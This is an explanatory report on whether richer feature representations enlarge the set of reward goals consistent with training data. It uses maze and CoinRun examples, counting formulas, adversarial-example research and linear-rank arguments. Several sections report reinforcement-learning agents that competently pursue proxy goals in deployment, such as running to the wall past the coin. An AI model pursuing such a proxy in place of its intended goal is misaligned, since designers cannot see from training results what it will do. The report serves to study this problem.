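# Does a richer feature representation always enlarge the set of goals consistent with training data?

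## What are features, goals and the set of goals that fit the training data?

A machine-learning system learns from a finite number of training situations, and more than one goal can usually account for the rewards it received in them. Its designers need to know which of these goals it has learned, because goals that fit the same training rewards can lead to different behaviour afterwards. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, such as an object's colour. One argument holds that every predictive feature added to the system's representation of the world multiplies the goals that fit the training data, though this may not be true in general. A new feature lets the system express new goals, some of which will fit the old data. However, some features only repeat what others already show, and a new feature can also reveal a difference between two goals that further training can then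 use to exclude one of them. The number of fitting goals also doesn't determine by itself which one the system will learn.

### Features and representations

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a setting simple enough to define the terms. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts its behaviour towards those that earn reward. Each agent moved through 8-by-8 mazes that held a goal object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned +1 and every other move earned -0.1. Some mazes also held a distractor, a different object with no effect on reward.

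This report uses a simplified version as its running example. Every training maze contains a red cross and a blue ring. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cross and 0 for reaching the ring, and there is no penalty for moving. The designers' intended goal is for the agent to go to crosses of any colour.

Formally, a feature is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use this definition for images, with real numbers as the values, and give the example of a function that captures how "furry" an image is. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the feature's value, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the running example, y is +1 for the object that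 gives reward and −1 for the other, and shape is scored +1 for a cross and −1 for a ring. If the agent meets the two objects equally often, the shape scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and y·f(x) is always 1, so its average is 1, the highest possible on this scale. Colour, scored +1 for red and −1 for blue, also averages 1, so shape and colour predict reward equally well in these mazes.

A representation is the list of features an agent uses to describe a situation. For a situation x, φ(x) is the list of x's values on those features. An agent that sees only shape has one feature, so there are two possible feature combinations, "cross" and "ring". An agent has a richer representation if it keeps all of these features and adds others.

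Real systems are rarely given a list of features. Brown and Young's agents received 128 by 128 pixel images, from which their neural networks had to extract shape and colour. Ilyas and colleagues found that standard image datasets contain highly predictive features that people cannot perceive. A designer who lists the features of a task may therefore leave out some that the learner uses.

### Goals and the set that fits

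A goal, or objective, is a function g from feature values to reward or preference. The usual definition in reinforcement learning is wider. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines a goal as any reward function over a state, an action and the next state. The narrower definition makes explicit that a learner can only reward differences that its features capture, so an agent that sees only shape cannot prefer a red cross to a blue one.

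Ascribing a goal to an agent in this sense describes its behaviour and leaves open how it works internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) separate the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from an objective that the system represents internally and searches for ways to achieve. They point out that the first kind is easy to ascribe, since even a bottle cap "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Ascribing a goal therefore needs some evidence that the description is informative, which Brown and Young provide for their mazes. They placed 108 agents in new mazes with two objects each, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and fitted one score per object to each agent's choices. In 89.73% of the pairs held out from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an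 agent would reach more often. Nothing in training had forced the agents to choose this consistently, but a function from objects to values summarises their choices well.

The hypothesis class H is the collection of all goals that the learner can express in its representation. Suppose that a goal can only mark each feature combination as wanted (reward 1) or unwanted (reward 0). With shape alone there are two combinations and two choices for each, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 goals. The consistent set V contains those that fit all the training data:

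V = {g in H : g(φ(x_i)) = r_i for every training situation x_i}

Here x_i is the i-th training situation (in the example, reaching a particular object), φ(x_i) is the learner's list of feature values for that situation, g(φ(x_i)) is the reward that goal g assigns to those values, and r_i is the reward the learner received. A goal g belongs to V only if g(φ(x_i)) equals r_i in every training situation.

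| Goal | Reward for a cross | Reward for a ring | Fits red cross, reward 1 | Fits blue ring, reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek both | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Seek crosses only | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Seek rings only | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| Seek neither | 0 | 0 | no | yes |

The red cross removes two of the four goals and the blue ring removes "seek both", which leaves one goal. The consistent set is also called the version space, a term from Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977). His algorithm kept a representation of all the rules consistent with the data so far and removed those that conflicted with each new instance. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

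Only one goal remains here, but that number depends on H and the training data. Brown and Young's mazes also contained diamonds and plus signs. An agent that could recognise all four shapes would have 2⁴ = 16 possible goals, and 4 of them would fit training on crosses and rings, because the data give no information about the reward for diamonds or plus signs. The set of goals that fit can also be empty. If a cross gave a reward of 1 in one maze and 0 in the next, no goal defined on shape alone would fit both.

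When V has several members, the learner's prior, the weight it gives to each goal before it sees any data, has to select among them. The prior is easy to confuse with the hypothesis class, since both are a kind of bias. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* calls the hypothesis class a language bias and the prior a preference bias. A language bias restricts what the learner can express. Decision trees illustrate a preference bias, because they can represent any function of true-or-false inputs, but the algorithms that build them favour small trees. In a neural network, the prior is implied by the architecture and the training method rather than written down.

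### Exact rewards, labels and comparisons

The formula for V assumes that the learner receives exact rewards. Many systems learn from coarser feedback, so more goals fit the training data. As an example, suppose a goal assigns 0, 1 or 2 to each shape. H then has 3 × 3 = 9 members, each written as a pair (value of a cross, value of a ring).

With exact rewards of 1 and 0, only (1, 0) fits. With class labels, the learner knows only that crosses are "wanted" and rings are "unwanted". If "wanted" means any value above 0, both (1, 0) and (2, 0) fit. With a comparison, the learner knows only that reaching the cross is better than reaching the ring, so (2, 1) fits as well. The representation and the mazes are the same in all three cases, but the number of goals that fit rises from one to three as the signal changes, so a claim about that number is incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

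In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. In tasks with many steps, some remains even if the learner sees the exact total reward for each episode, because reward can move from one step to another without changing any total. They also showed that comparisons by a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than comparisons by one who makes none, provided that the mistakes follow a known pattern in which close calls go wrong more often. Under the standard version of that model, the chance of preferring the cross is e^g(cross) / (e^g(cross) + e^g(ring)). This is about 73% for (1, 0) and about 88% for (2, 0), so a long record of choices is enough to distinguish them. It is not enough to distinguish (1, 0) from (2, 1), because the difference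 in value is 1 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Some of the leftover ambiguity is harmless. Given a choice between a cross and a ring, an agent with any of the three goals should pick the cross. But if a maze holds only a ring and doing nothing is worth 0, only an agent with goal (2, 1) has a reason to fetch the ring. Skalse and colleagues judge ambiguity by how the learned reward will be used, and consider it harmless when all the fitting goals lead to the same result.

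### Appending a feature and replacing the representation

Giving a learner "better features" can mean either of two changes, which have different consequences. One is to append a feature f to the existing list, so that φ(x) becomes (φ(x), f(x)). As long as the learner may ignore f, the hypothesis classes are nested, meaning that the richer one contains every goal in the poorer one.

Replacing the representation gives no such guarantee. If the agent is given colour instead of shape, it again has four goals, and again exactly one fits, "seek red things only". The consistent set still has one member, but it is a different goal, and H no longer contains the intended goal. The training mazes would not reveal this, since the red object and the cross are always the same object. Colour and shape are both poor representations here, and neither is richer than the other. Only appending colour to shape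 makes a richer one, and doing so changes the number of goals that fit.

In practice, a new camera or a retrained network may add some distinctions and lose others, so calling the result richer in the sense used here requires checking that it keeps all the earlier distinctions.

### Good results in training, another goal in deployment

Deployment is the set of situations the agent meets after training. Suppose the agent now finds a blue cross and a red ring. An agent that seeks crosses goes to the blue cross, and an agent that seeks red things goes to the red ring, even though both received the same rewards in training. "Seek red things" is a proxy, a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. "Proxy" can also mean the feature behind such a goal, here colour.

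Goal misgeneralization is the term researchers use when an agent competently pursues a proxy in deployment. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) require that the system still be capable of what the intended goal demands, and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. An agent that wanders about or gets stuck has merely failed to generalise its skills. They also stress that the feedback in training can be entirely correct. The rewards in the red-cross mazes, for example, contained no mistake. On their account, which of two equally successful solutions emerges depends on the model's inductive biases (its prior, in the terms used above) and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

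Hubinger and colleagues described the pattern in 2019 with an imagined maze task in which every door is red, so that "reached a door" and "reached something red" earn the same rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent learned a video game, CoinRun, in levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin by. Langosco and colleagues say this requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later, though these two conditions do not guarantee it.

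*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the second condition exactly and calls it goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations available in training, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The red-cross mazes are ambiguous between "seek crosses" and "seek red things". This definition is looser than the formula for V because it compares only optimal policies, not exact rewards. For example, a goal that gives a reward of 2 for a cross and one that gives a reward of 1 have the same optimal policies in these mazes, although exact rewards would exclude one of them.

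Actual training rules out fewer goals than the strict definition of V does, because it rarely ends in a perfect fit. Shah and colleagues describe a grid game in which an agent earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The training data contained evidence against valuing shields for their own sake, since only apples earned reward, but an agent that valued them still scored well enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For example, if the total reward in each situation lies between 0 and 1, and one training maze in a hundred pairs a blue cross with a red ring, an agent that seeks red things loses at most 0.01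 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score can therefore produce that agent, even though the strict definition of V excludes its goal at the first such maze. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often, because it makes no assumption about the learner's prior.

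## Why would adding predictive features multiply the goals that fit?

Suppose the agent in the red-cross mazes, which could distinguish only shapes, can also tell red from blue, while the mazes and rewards stay the same. "Seek crosses only" still fits the training data, because the agent can ignore colour, and so do three goals that it could not express before. Whenever a learner gains a feature that it may ignore, every goal that fit before still fits, and new ones usually do too. If the features always agree in training, five of them allow over a billion fitting goals. This mathematical result leaves open whether real training data contain many such features, and most of the evidence on that comes from image recognition.

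### Why the set cannot shrink

Let H be the hypothesis class for a representation φ, and let H′ be the class for the richer representation (φ, f), which appends a feature f. Take any goal g in H that fits the training data, so that g(φ(x_i)) = r_i for every training situation x_i. Now define a goal g′ that ignores the new feature:

g′(φ(x), f(x)) = g(φ(x))

If the classes are nested, g′ belongs to H′. It gives the same reward as g, r_i, in every training situation, so it fits too. Different goals in H have different counterparts in H′, because they give different rewards for some value of φ and adding a feature doesn't change that. Every goal in the old consistent set V therefore has its own counterpart in the new set V′, so V′ has at least as many members as V.

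The proof assumes that the classes are nested, since otherwise the learner might be unable to express g′. It also assumes that the situations and rewards in the data stay the same. The second assumption can fail in reinforcement learning, where an agent's choices partly determine which situations it encounters. An agent that can see colour may explore differently and so collect different rewards.

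The proof uses only the fact that g and g′ agree in every training situation, so it also works when the learner receives class labels or comparisons instead of exact rewards. It still works if a goal counts as fitting when its error is small enough, because g′ makes the same errors as g. When rewards can be any real number, both sets may be infinite, so counting goals no longer shows which set is larger, but V′ still contains a copy of every goal in V. In the mazes, a real-valued goal based on shape alone must give 1 for a cross and 0 for a ring, but once colour is added, it can give a blue cross or a red ring any value.

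The proof doesn't require f to be predictive, and it doesn't show that V′ is strictly larger than V. To address both points, we need to count the goals that fit.

### Counting the goals that fit

Shape and colour give four feature combinations, but the training mazes contain only two, the red cross and the blue ring. A goal that fits must assign 1 to the red cross and 0 to the blue ring. It can assign either value to each of the other two, the blue cross and the red ring, so 2 × 2 = 4 goals fit.

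| Goal | Red cross (in training) | Blue ring (in training) | Blue cross (not in training) | Red ring (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same reasoning gives a general formula. A yes/no feature has two values, so k of them give 2^k combinations. If the learner can express any function that marks each combination as wanted or unwanted, it has 2^(2^k) goals. Let m be the number of distinct combinations in the training data, and assume that no combination appears with two different rewards. A fitting goal has to match the data on those m combinations and can take either value on each of the other 2^k − m. The number of fitting goals is therefore

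2^(2^k − m)

For shape alone, k = 1 and m = 2, which gives 2^0 = 1. For shape and colour, k = 2 and m = 2, which gives 2^2 = 4.

Adding one more yes/no feature doubles the number of possible combinations, from 2^k to 2^(k+1). The number of combinations in the training data rises by s, where s counts the old combinations that appear in training with both values of the new feature. The exponent therefore goes from 2^k − m to 2^(k+1) − (m + s), a rise of 2^k − s. Since s can't exceed 2^k, the exponent never falls. It stays the same only if every possible combination of the old features appears in training with both values of the new one. Otherwise, the number of fitting goals increases.

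The formula also shows why the argument concerns *predictive* features. If an agent that represents only shape gains a feature for whether the maze background is light or dark, and each background occurs with both shapes, then s = 2, the exponent doesn't rise, and only one goal fits. If it gains colour instead, s = 0 because the cross is always red and the ring always blue, and the count rises from 1 to 4. Any feature that predicts the reward perfectly in training also has s = 0, provided some old goal already fits. Each old combination then has a single reward, so the new feature can take only one value with it. This produces the largest increase possible, multiplying the count by 2^(2^k).

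The number of goals that fit therefore grows very fast as we add features that always agree in training. The training data contain only two combinations of features, one with all the properties of the rewarded object and one with none, so m stays at 2 however many features the agent has.

| Features | Possible combinations | Combinations not in training | Goals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
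| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 32 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

Each count is four times the square of the previous one. Most of the billion goals in the last row are arbitrary lists of 30 yes/no choices that nobody would think of as a goal, and they are counted only because the formula allows every function. With a narrower hypothesis class, the count grows more slowly. If a goal must name a single property, such as "seek red things", five agreeing features give 5 fitting goals, and each new feature adds one. If a goal can require any group of properties together, such as "red and cross", there are 2^k − 1 fitting goals, or 31 for five features, and each new feature roughly doubles the number. The set grows in all three cases, but whether the goals "multiply" depends on which combinations of features the learner can express.

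The formula doesn't cover the case where no goal fits the training data, as when one cross gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. If the two crosses differed in colour, adding colour as a feature could make some goals fit.

### How weak features combine into a strong one

The growth series assumes features that always match the reward. Few measurable properties of a real situation do, but a rule can combine many features that are each nearly useless alone, so a learner may still meet more than a handful of serious rivals to the intended goal.

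*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a mathematical model in which adding predictive features multiplies the goals that fit. A learner has to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p (95%, for example). Each of d other features equals ηy plus its own random noise, where η is a small number and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The paper shows that the average of the d weak features has the same sign as y more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d.

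Suppose d = 900 and η = 0.1, which just meets that condition. With a signal of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the sign of a single weak feature is right only 54% of the time, so someone who checked the features one at a time would keep x₁ and discard the other 900. Averaging all 900 leaves the signal at 0.1 but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√900, or about 0.033. The noise now has to be three standard deviations out to reverse the sign, so the average is right 99.9% of the time. In a thousand training situations, the rule based on x₁ makes about 50 mistakes and the average makes one or two.

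A learner doesn't need all 900 features either. The average of any 600 is right 99.3% of the time, and there are about 10^247 ways to choose 600 from 900. The resulting rules give nearly the same answers in training, but they rely on different features, so their answers can diverge if some of those features later change.

The model assumes that the noise is independent across features, and the result depends heavily on this. If the noise in every pair of features had a correlation of just 0.01, the average of all 900 would be right only about 83% of the time. The model therefore shows that many weak features can add up to a strong one, but not that they do in real data. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, and its accuracy improved as they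 let it use more of them.

That accuracy came with a vulnerability to small changes in the input, which also occurs in the model. Suppose an adversary can shift every feature by 0.2, a small change next to noise with a standard deviation of 1. Shifting each weak feature against the label changes its signal from 0.1 to −0.1, so the average goes from being right 99.9% of the time to being wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't reverse x₁, which is always +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the others non-robust. They prove that with p = 95%, any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19% of the time against this adversary.

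### Predictive features that people cannot perceive

By 2014, researchers had found that they could make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Images changed this way are called adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the small changes alter features that people don't perceive but that predict the correct label in ordinary photographs. Many other explanations treated the errors as defects in the network or accidents of limited data.

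Their test used images in which only such features could help. They trained a standard classifier, then altered each training image slightly until the classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations reflected only quirks of the original classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

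They chose the new labels in two ways. In one version the label was random, so an image's visible content carried almost no information about its label. In the other version the old class determined the new one, so every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. Visible content then predicted the training labels perfectly but pointed to the wrong class on the test photographs. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection.

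| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label determined by old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations in the random version can leave a slight link between visible content and the new label, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. The other version avoids this problem because any reliance on visible content lowers the score.

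The version with determined labels also closely resembles the red-cross mazes. Two rules fit its training labels. One gives the class assigned to the visible object, so it calls a dog a cat. The other responds to the imperceptible pattern. The rules agree throughout training but disagree on ordinary photographs, where a network that followed the visible rule would score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so the imperceptible features determined a large share of its answers, even though the visible object also predicted the training labels perfectly.

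A classifier's rule for one class is a goal in the sense used for the mazes because it marks each image as wanted or unwanted, so the same counting applies. But these experiments measured the labels assigned to images and did not show an agent pursuing an imperceptible feature.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for features of this kind in a simpler setting, linear rules that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He plotted how well each main direction of variation in the images predicted the label against how well it withstood small changes. The least robust directions were also the least predictive, so no single direction was both fragile and useful. But when he pooled the fragile directions, their combination was useful and still fragile, much as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

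Goh also found a gap in the definition. Combining a robust, predictive feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. If all imperceptible features were like this, they would be ordinary features with noise attached. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiment rules this out. Altering an image would flip only the useless part of such a mixture, so the new network would learn to link the useful part to the wrong class and would fail on the test photographs, but their networks did not fail. The definition alone still doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a formal count of "useful non-robust features" would include some that add no new information.

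### The dispute over whether these features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised the main objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They pointed out that even a meaningless pattern planted in images can lead a classifier to the desired label. A truly useful feature, they argued, should help under several kinds of training. They therefore built one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, and trained networks on each by four methods. One was ordinary training on labels. The other three use no labels. Contrastive learning matches different versions of the same image, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and a diffusion model removes added noise.

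Li and colleagues scored robust and non-robust features by the accuracy a simple classifier could reach using what the network had learned from them, divided by the accuracy after training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under every training method, while non-robust features fell as low as 0.307. The contrast was sharper on Tiny-ImageNet, where non-robust features scored 0.645 with labels but 0.141 with a diffusion model, compared with 0.861 for robust features with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

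This is a good reason not to call them general knowledge about cats and dogs, but goals based on them can still fit the training data. A goal fits if it gives the right answers under the training signal the learner receives. A pattern that would be useless to a diffusion model can still predict the labels in a supervised task, and a goal based on a planted pattern that always accompanies one label would fit too. The objection matters more for predicting which rivals a particular system has. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and these too transferred poorly to other methods. A list of imperceptible features found in one system may therefore be of little use for another that learned differently.

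Another criticism is that some adversarial examples involve no predictive feature. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for determined ones. They then altered the images to fool one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting values. New networks trained on these images reached only 11.3% and 7.8%, about as good as guessing. This supports the earlier result by showing that relabelling altered images doesn't produce accuracy unless the alterations involve something that several networks have learned from the data. It also means that an adversarial example doesn't prove that another predictive feature exists. Crawford and colleagues found that the two kinds of weakness tend to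 appear at different strengths of attack. When each pixel value could change by at most 3/255, about 40% of the successful alterations left the other networks' outputs almost unchanged. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did.

Other researchers accept the relabelling result but describe the features differently. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition, but each feature then slightly activates others. An adversary can slightly change many overlapping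 features at once so that their combined effect on a target feature is large.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to attack, and training networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only how this training affected overlap, which they had to measure indirectly. They suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the alterations contain mixtures of ordinary useful features, but they did not test this explanation on relabelled images.

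If either account is right, imperceptible features are faint or partial versions of familiar ones, and there may be fewer independent features than the pixel patterns suggest. The rival rules would still differ. Given a dog picture with faint traces of cat, a rule that responds to the traces would label it a cat, while a rule that responds to the visible animal would label it a dog.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the random-label version from photographs to five sets of medical images. Networks trained on the altered images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They also compared networks that could use every feature with networks trained to resist small changes, which rely mainly on robust features. On the tissue slides, the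 networks using every feature scored 88.55% and the resistant networks scored 76.08%. When the test images were blurred, made noisy or distorted in other ways, the order reversed, with the networks using every feature scoring 24.89% and the resistant networks 45.78%. Four of the five image sets showed this reversal. The experiments used 32 by 32 pixel images, one type of network and artificial distortions, so they don't show how large the effect would be on, say, scans from a different hospital.

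Imperceptible features can also point to a different class than visible ones in unaltered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard and a robust version of the same network on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. The standard version was more accurate overall (76.15% against 70.4%), but on 2,140 photographs (4.28%) only the robust version was right. They attribute these errors to non-robust cues that point to the wrong class. When they removed fine detail from those photographs, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

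Part of that recovery is probably due to how the photographs were selected. They were chosen because the standard network had failed on them, so almost any disturbance would correct some of its answers. Two imperfect networks will also disagree on some images whatever features they use. The photographs that only the standard network had classified correctly are more informative. Its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 23.7% after heavier filtering, while its accuracy on photographs that both networks had classified correctly was still 85.1% after milder filtering. The difference in filter strength means these figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the view that the standard network often depends on fine detail on images that the robust one gets wrong.

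### Rival goals that nobody can list

A designer who knows about shape and colour can list all four goals that fit the red-cross mazes and see what is missing from the training data. Adding a maze where a blue cross gives a reward of 1 rules out "red" and "red and cross". Adding a maze where a red ring gives 0 rules out "red or cross", which leaves only the intended goal, "cross".

Now suppose the program that draws the mazes adds a faint pattern of pixels along the edges of every cross, whatever its colour, but not to rings. The designer can't see the pattern, but the agent can use it. There are now three features and eight combinations. Even with the designer's two new mazes, training contains only four of these combinations, so 2^(8 − 4) = 16 goals fit. The designer believes that only one does. The other 15 include "seek the edge pattern" and "seek crosses that have the edge pattern".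 Adding more mazes won't help as long as the same program draws them, because every cross will still have the pattern.

Imperceptible features make the set of rival goals hard to count and, for the same reason, hard to reduce. To separate two features in training, someone has to create a situation where one is present without the other, which normally requires knowing what the features are.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to get around this by filtering the data. They took a network trained to resist small changes and used it to build a new set of images containing mainly the features it relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with some resistance to attack, which suggested that the fragile features were largely gone. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10, a network trained on the filtered images was right 42.2% of the time under a weak attack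 and 2.0% under a stronger one. A network trained directly to resist attacks was right 61.6% of the time under the stronger attack. Most of the successful attacks on the network trained on filtered images again used predictive features. Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that robust features can contain useful non-robust ones, so a new network trained on the filtered images can still pick out the fragile parts.

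Adversarial training, the method that produces the resistant networks, doesn't require anyone to name the features. At each step, a program searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to give the correct answer anyway. The search can vary features that no one has identified, but only through the kinds of change its designers allow, usually with a limit on how far each pixel or the whole image may move. In the maze example, adversarial training could reduce the agent's reliance on the edge pattern if the pattern is faint enough to fall within that limit, but it would not address an unnoticed feature that takes a larger change to remove.

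## When does an added feature let in no new goals?

When five features always agree in training, a billion goals fit the data because the learner can express every function of those features. Many methods for learning rewards consider only goals that are weighted sums of features. If such a learner receives exact rewards, an added feature usually lets in no new goals, because it has weight zero in every goal that fits. The exception is a feature whose training values equal a weighted sum of the old ones. This result holds less well when the learner only has to fit the rewards approximately, and it doesn't hold when the learner receives comparisons or labels instead.

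### Weighted sums and exact rewards

CoinRun, the video game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the coin, makes a convenient example. In a simplified version, the feature *coin* is 1 if the agent reached the coin in an episode and 0 otherwise, and *wall* is 1 if it reached the wall at the right-hand end. A goal gives each feature a weight, and the reward for an episode is

g = w_c · coin + w_w · wall

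The designers intend the weights (1, 0), which reward the coin only.

If the coin always lies against the wall, the agent reaches both or neither. Reaching both earns 1, so w_c + w_w = 1, and reaching neither earns 0 whatever the weights are. Every point on that line therefore fits, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Even (3, −2) fits, although it penalises reaching the wall without the coin. With the coin feature alone, only a weight of 1 would fit, so adding the wall feature expands the set of consistent goals from a single point to a line.

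Suppose one level has its coin on a ledge halfway along, and the agent misses it and runs on to the wall. The coin feature is 0, the wall feature is 1 and the reward is 0, so w_w must be 0 and w_c must be 1. That one episode rules out every goal on the line except the intended one.

For the general case, let Φ be a table with one row for each of n training situations and one column for each of d features. Let w be the list of weights and r the list of rewards. A goal fits if Φw = r. If w₀ is one set of weights that fits, another set w also fits exactly when Φ(w − w₀) = 0, meaning that the change in weights alters no training reward. These changes form a flat space (a point, a line, a plane and so on) of dimension

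d − rank(Φ)

The rank is the number of columns left after removing every column that is a weighted sum of the columns before it. When coin and wall always agree, the rank is 1, so the set of consistent goals is a line, with dimension 2 − 1 = 1. The extra episode raises the rank to 2, which reduces the set to a point, with dimension 0.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same argument to tasks with many steps, where a reward function is a list with one number for each combination of state, action and next state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the list has 400 numbers. Suppose the learner knows the exact average total reward of some policies. Each total is a weighted sum of the 400 numbers, so each adds one equation. But reward can move between steps without changing any total, and the paper's formula implies that at most 31 of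 these equations are independent. The reward functions that fit the totals therefore form a space of at least 369 dimensions, however many policies the learner evaluates.

### The two cases for a new column

Suppose some weights w₀ on the old features fit the training data, so Φw₀ = r. The learner then gains a feature whose training values form a column f. A goal now consists of weights w on the old features and a weight v on the new one, and it fits if Φw + vf = r.

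If f is a weighted sum of the old columns, then f = Φc for some vector c, and the condition becomes Φ(w + vc) = r. The learner can choose any v and subtract vc from the old weights to compensate, so the dimension of the solution set rises by one.

This case assumes that f is not a weighted sum of the old columns. Rearranging gives vf = r − Φw = Φ(w₀ − w), which is a weighted sum of the old columns. If v were nonzero, dividing by it would make f such a sum too, contradicting the assumption. So v = 0 in every goal that fits, and the new set is an exact copy of the old one.

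An added feature creates ambiguity only if it is redundant, meaning that a weighted sum of the old features reproduces it. A feature can be computed from the old ones in another way without being redundant in this sense. For example, if the agent can collect 0, 1 or 2 coins, the square of that number is 0, 1 or 4, but multiplying 0, 1 and 2 by the same number never gives 0, 1 and 4. If the reward equals the number of coins and all three outcomes occur in training, the square gets weight zero.

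By this result, a feature that matches the reward perfectly in training always adds a dimension, because f = r = Φw₀ makes it redundant. A feature that matches the reward in 99% of situations gets weight zero unless a weighted sum of the other features reproduces it, including its errors. For weighted sums and exact rewards, the argument that predictive features multiply goals therefore holds for perfect proxies but generally not for imperfect ones.

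The restriction to weighted sums is much of the reason an added feature can let in no new goals. Suppose the training data contain a cross on a light background and a cross on a dark one, both with reward 1, and a ring on a dark background with reward 0. The two crosses have the same reward, so the background must have weight zero, and only one weighted sum of shape and background fits. A learner that can express any yes/no function of the two features still has two goals that fit, because it has never seen a ring on a light background. In a weighted sum, the background has the same effect whatever the shape, so that ring must also get reward 0. If the learner also receives a constant and all the products of its k yes/no features as extra columns, it has 2^k columns and can again express any function. With m distinct combinations in training, the rank is m and the set of weights that fit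 has dimension 2^k − m, which is also the exponent in the count for arbitrary functions.

The rank also can't exceed the number of training situations. With 900 features and 1,000 situations, every column can be independent, and then only one set of weights fits. With 900 features and 100 situations, at least 800 dimensions remain. Once the rank reaches 100, any further feature is redundant, even one made of random numbers, because 100 independent columns can reproduce any list of 100 values. A designer can rely on the rank argument only when the training situations outnumber the features and differ enough to distinguish the features from one another. In a neural network, the argument applies at most to the final layer, which typically takes a weighted sum of features computed by earlier layers. Those features change during training.

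### When a proxy almost always agrees

Rank is the same whether two features differ in half of all situations or in one in a million. However, learners rarely fit their training rewards exactly, and a small tolerance for error can remove most of the protection against new goals.

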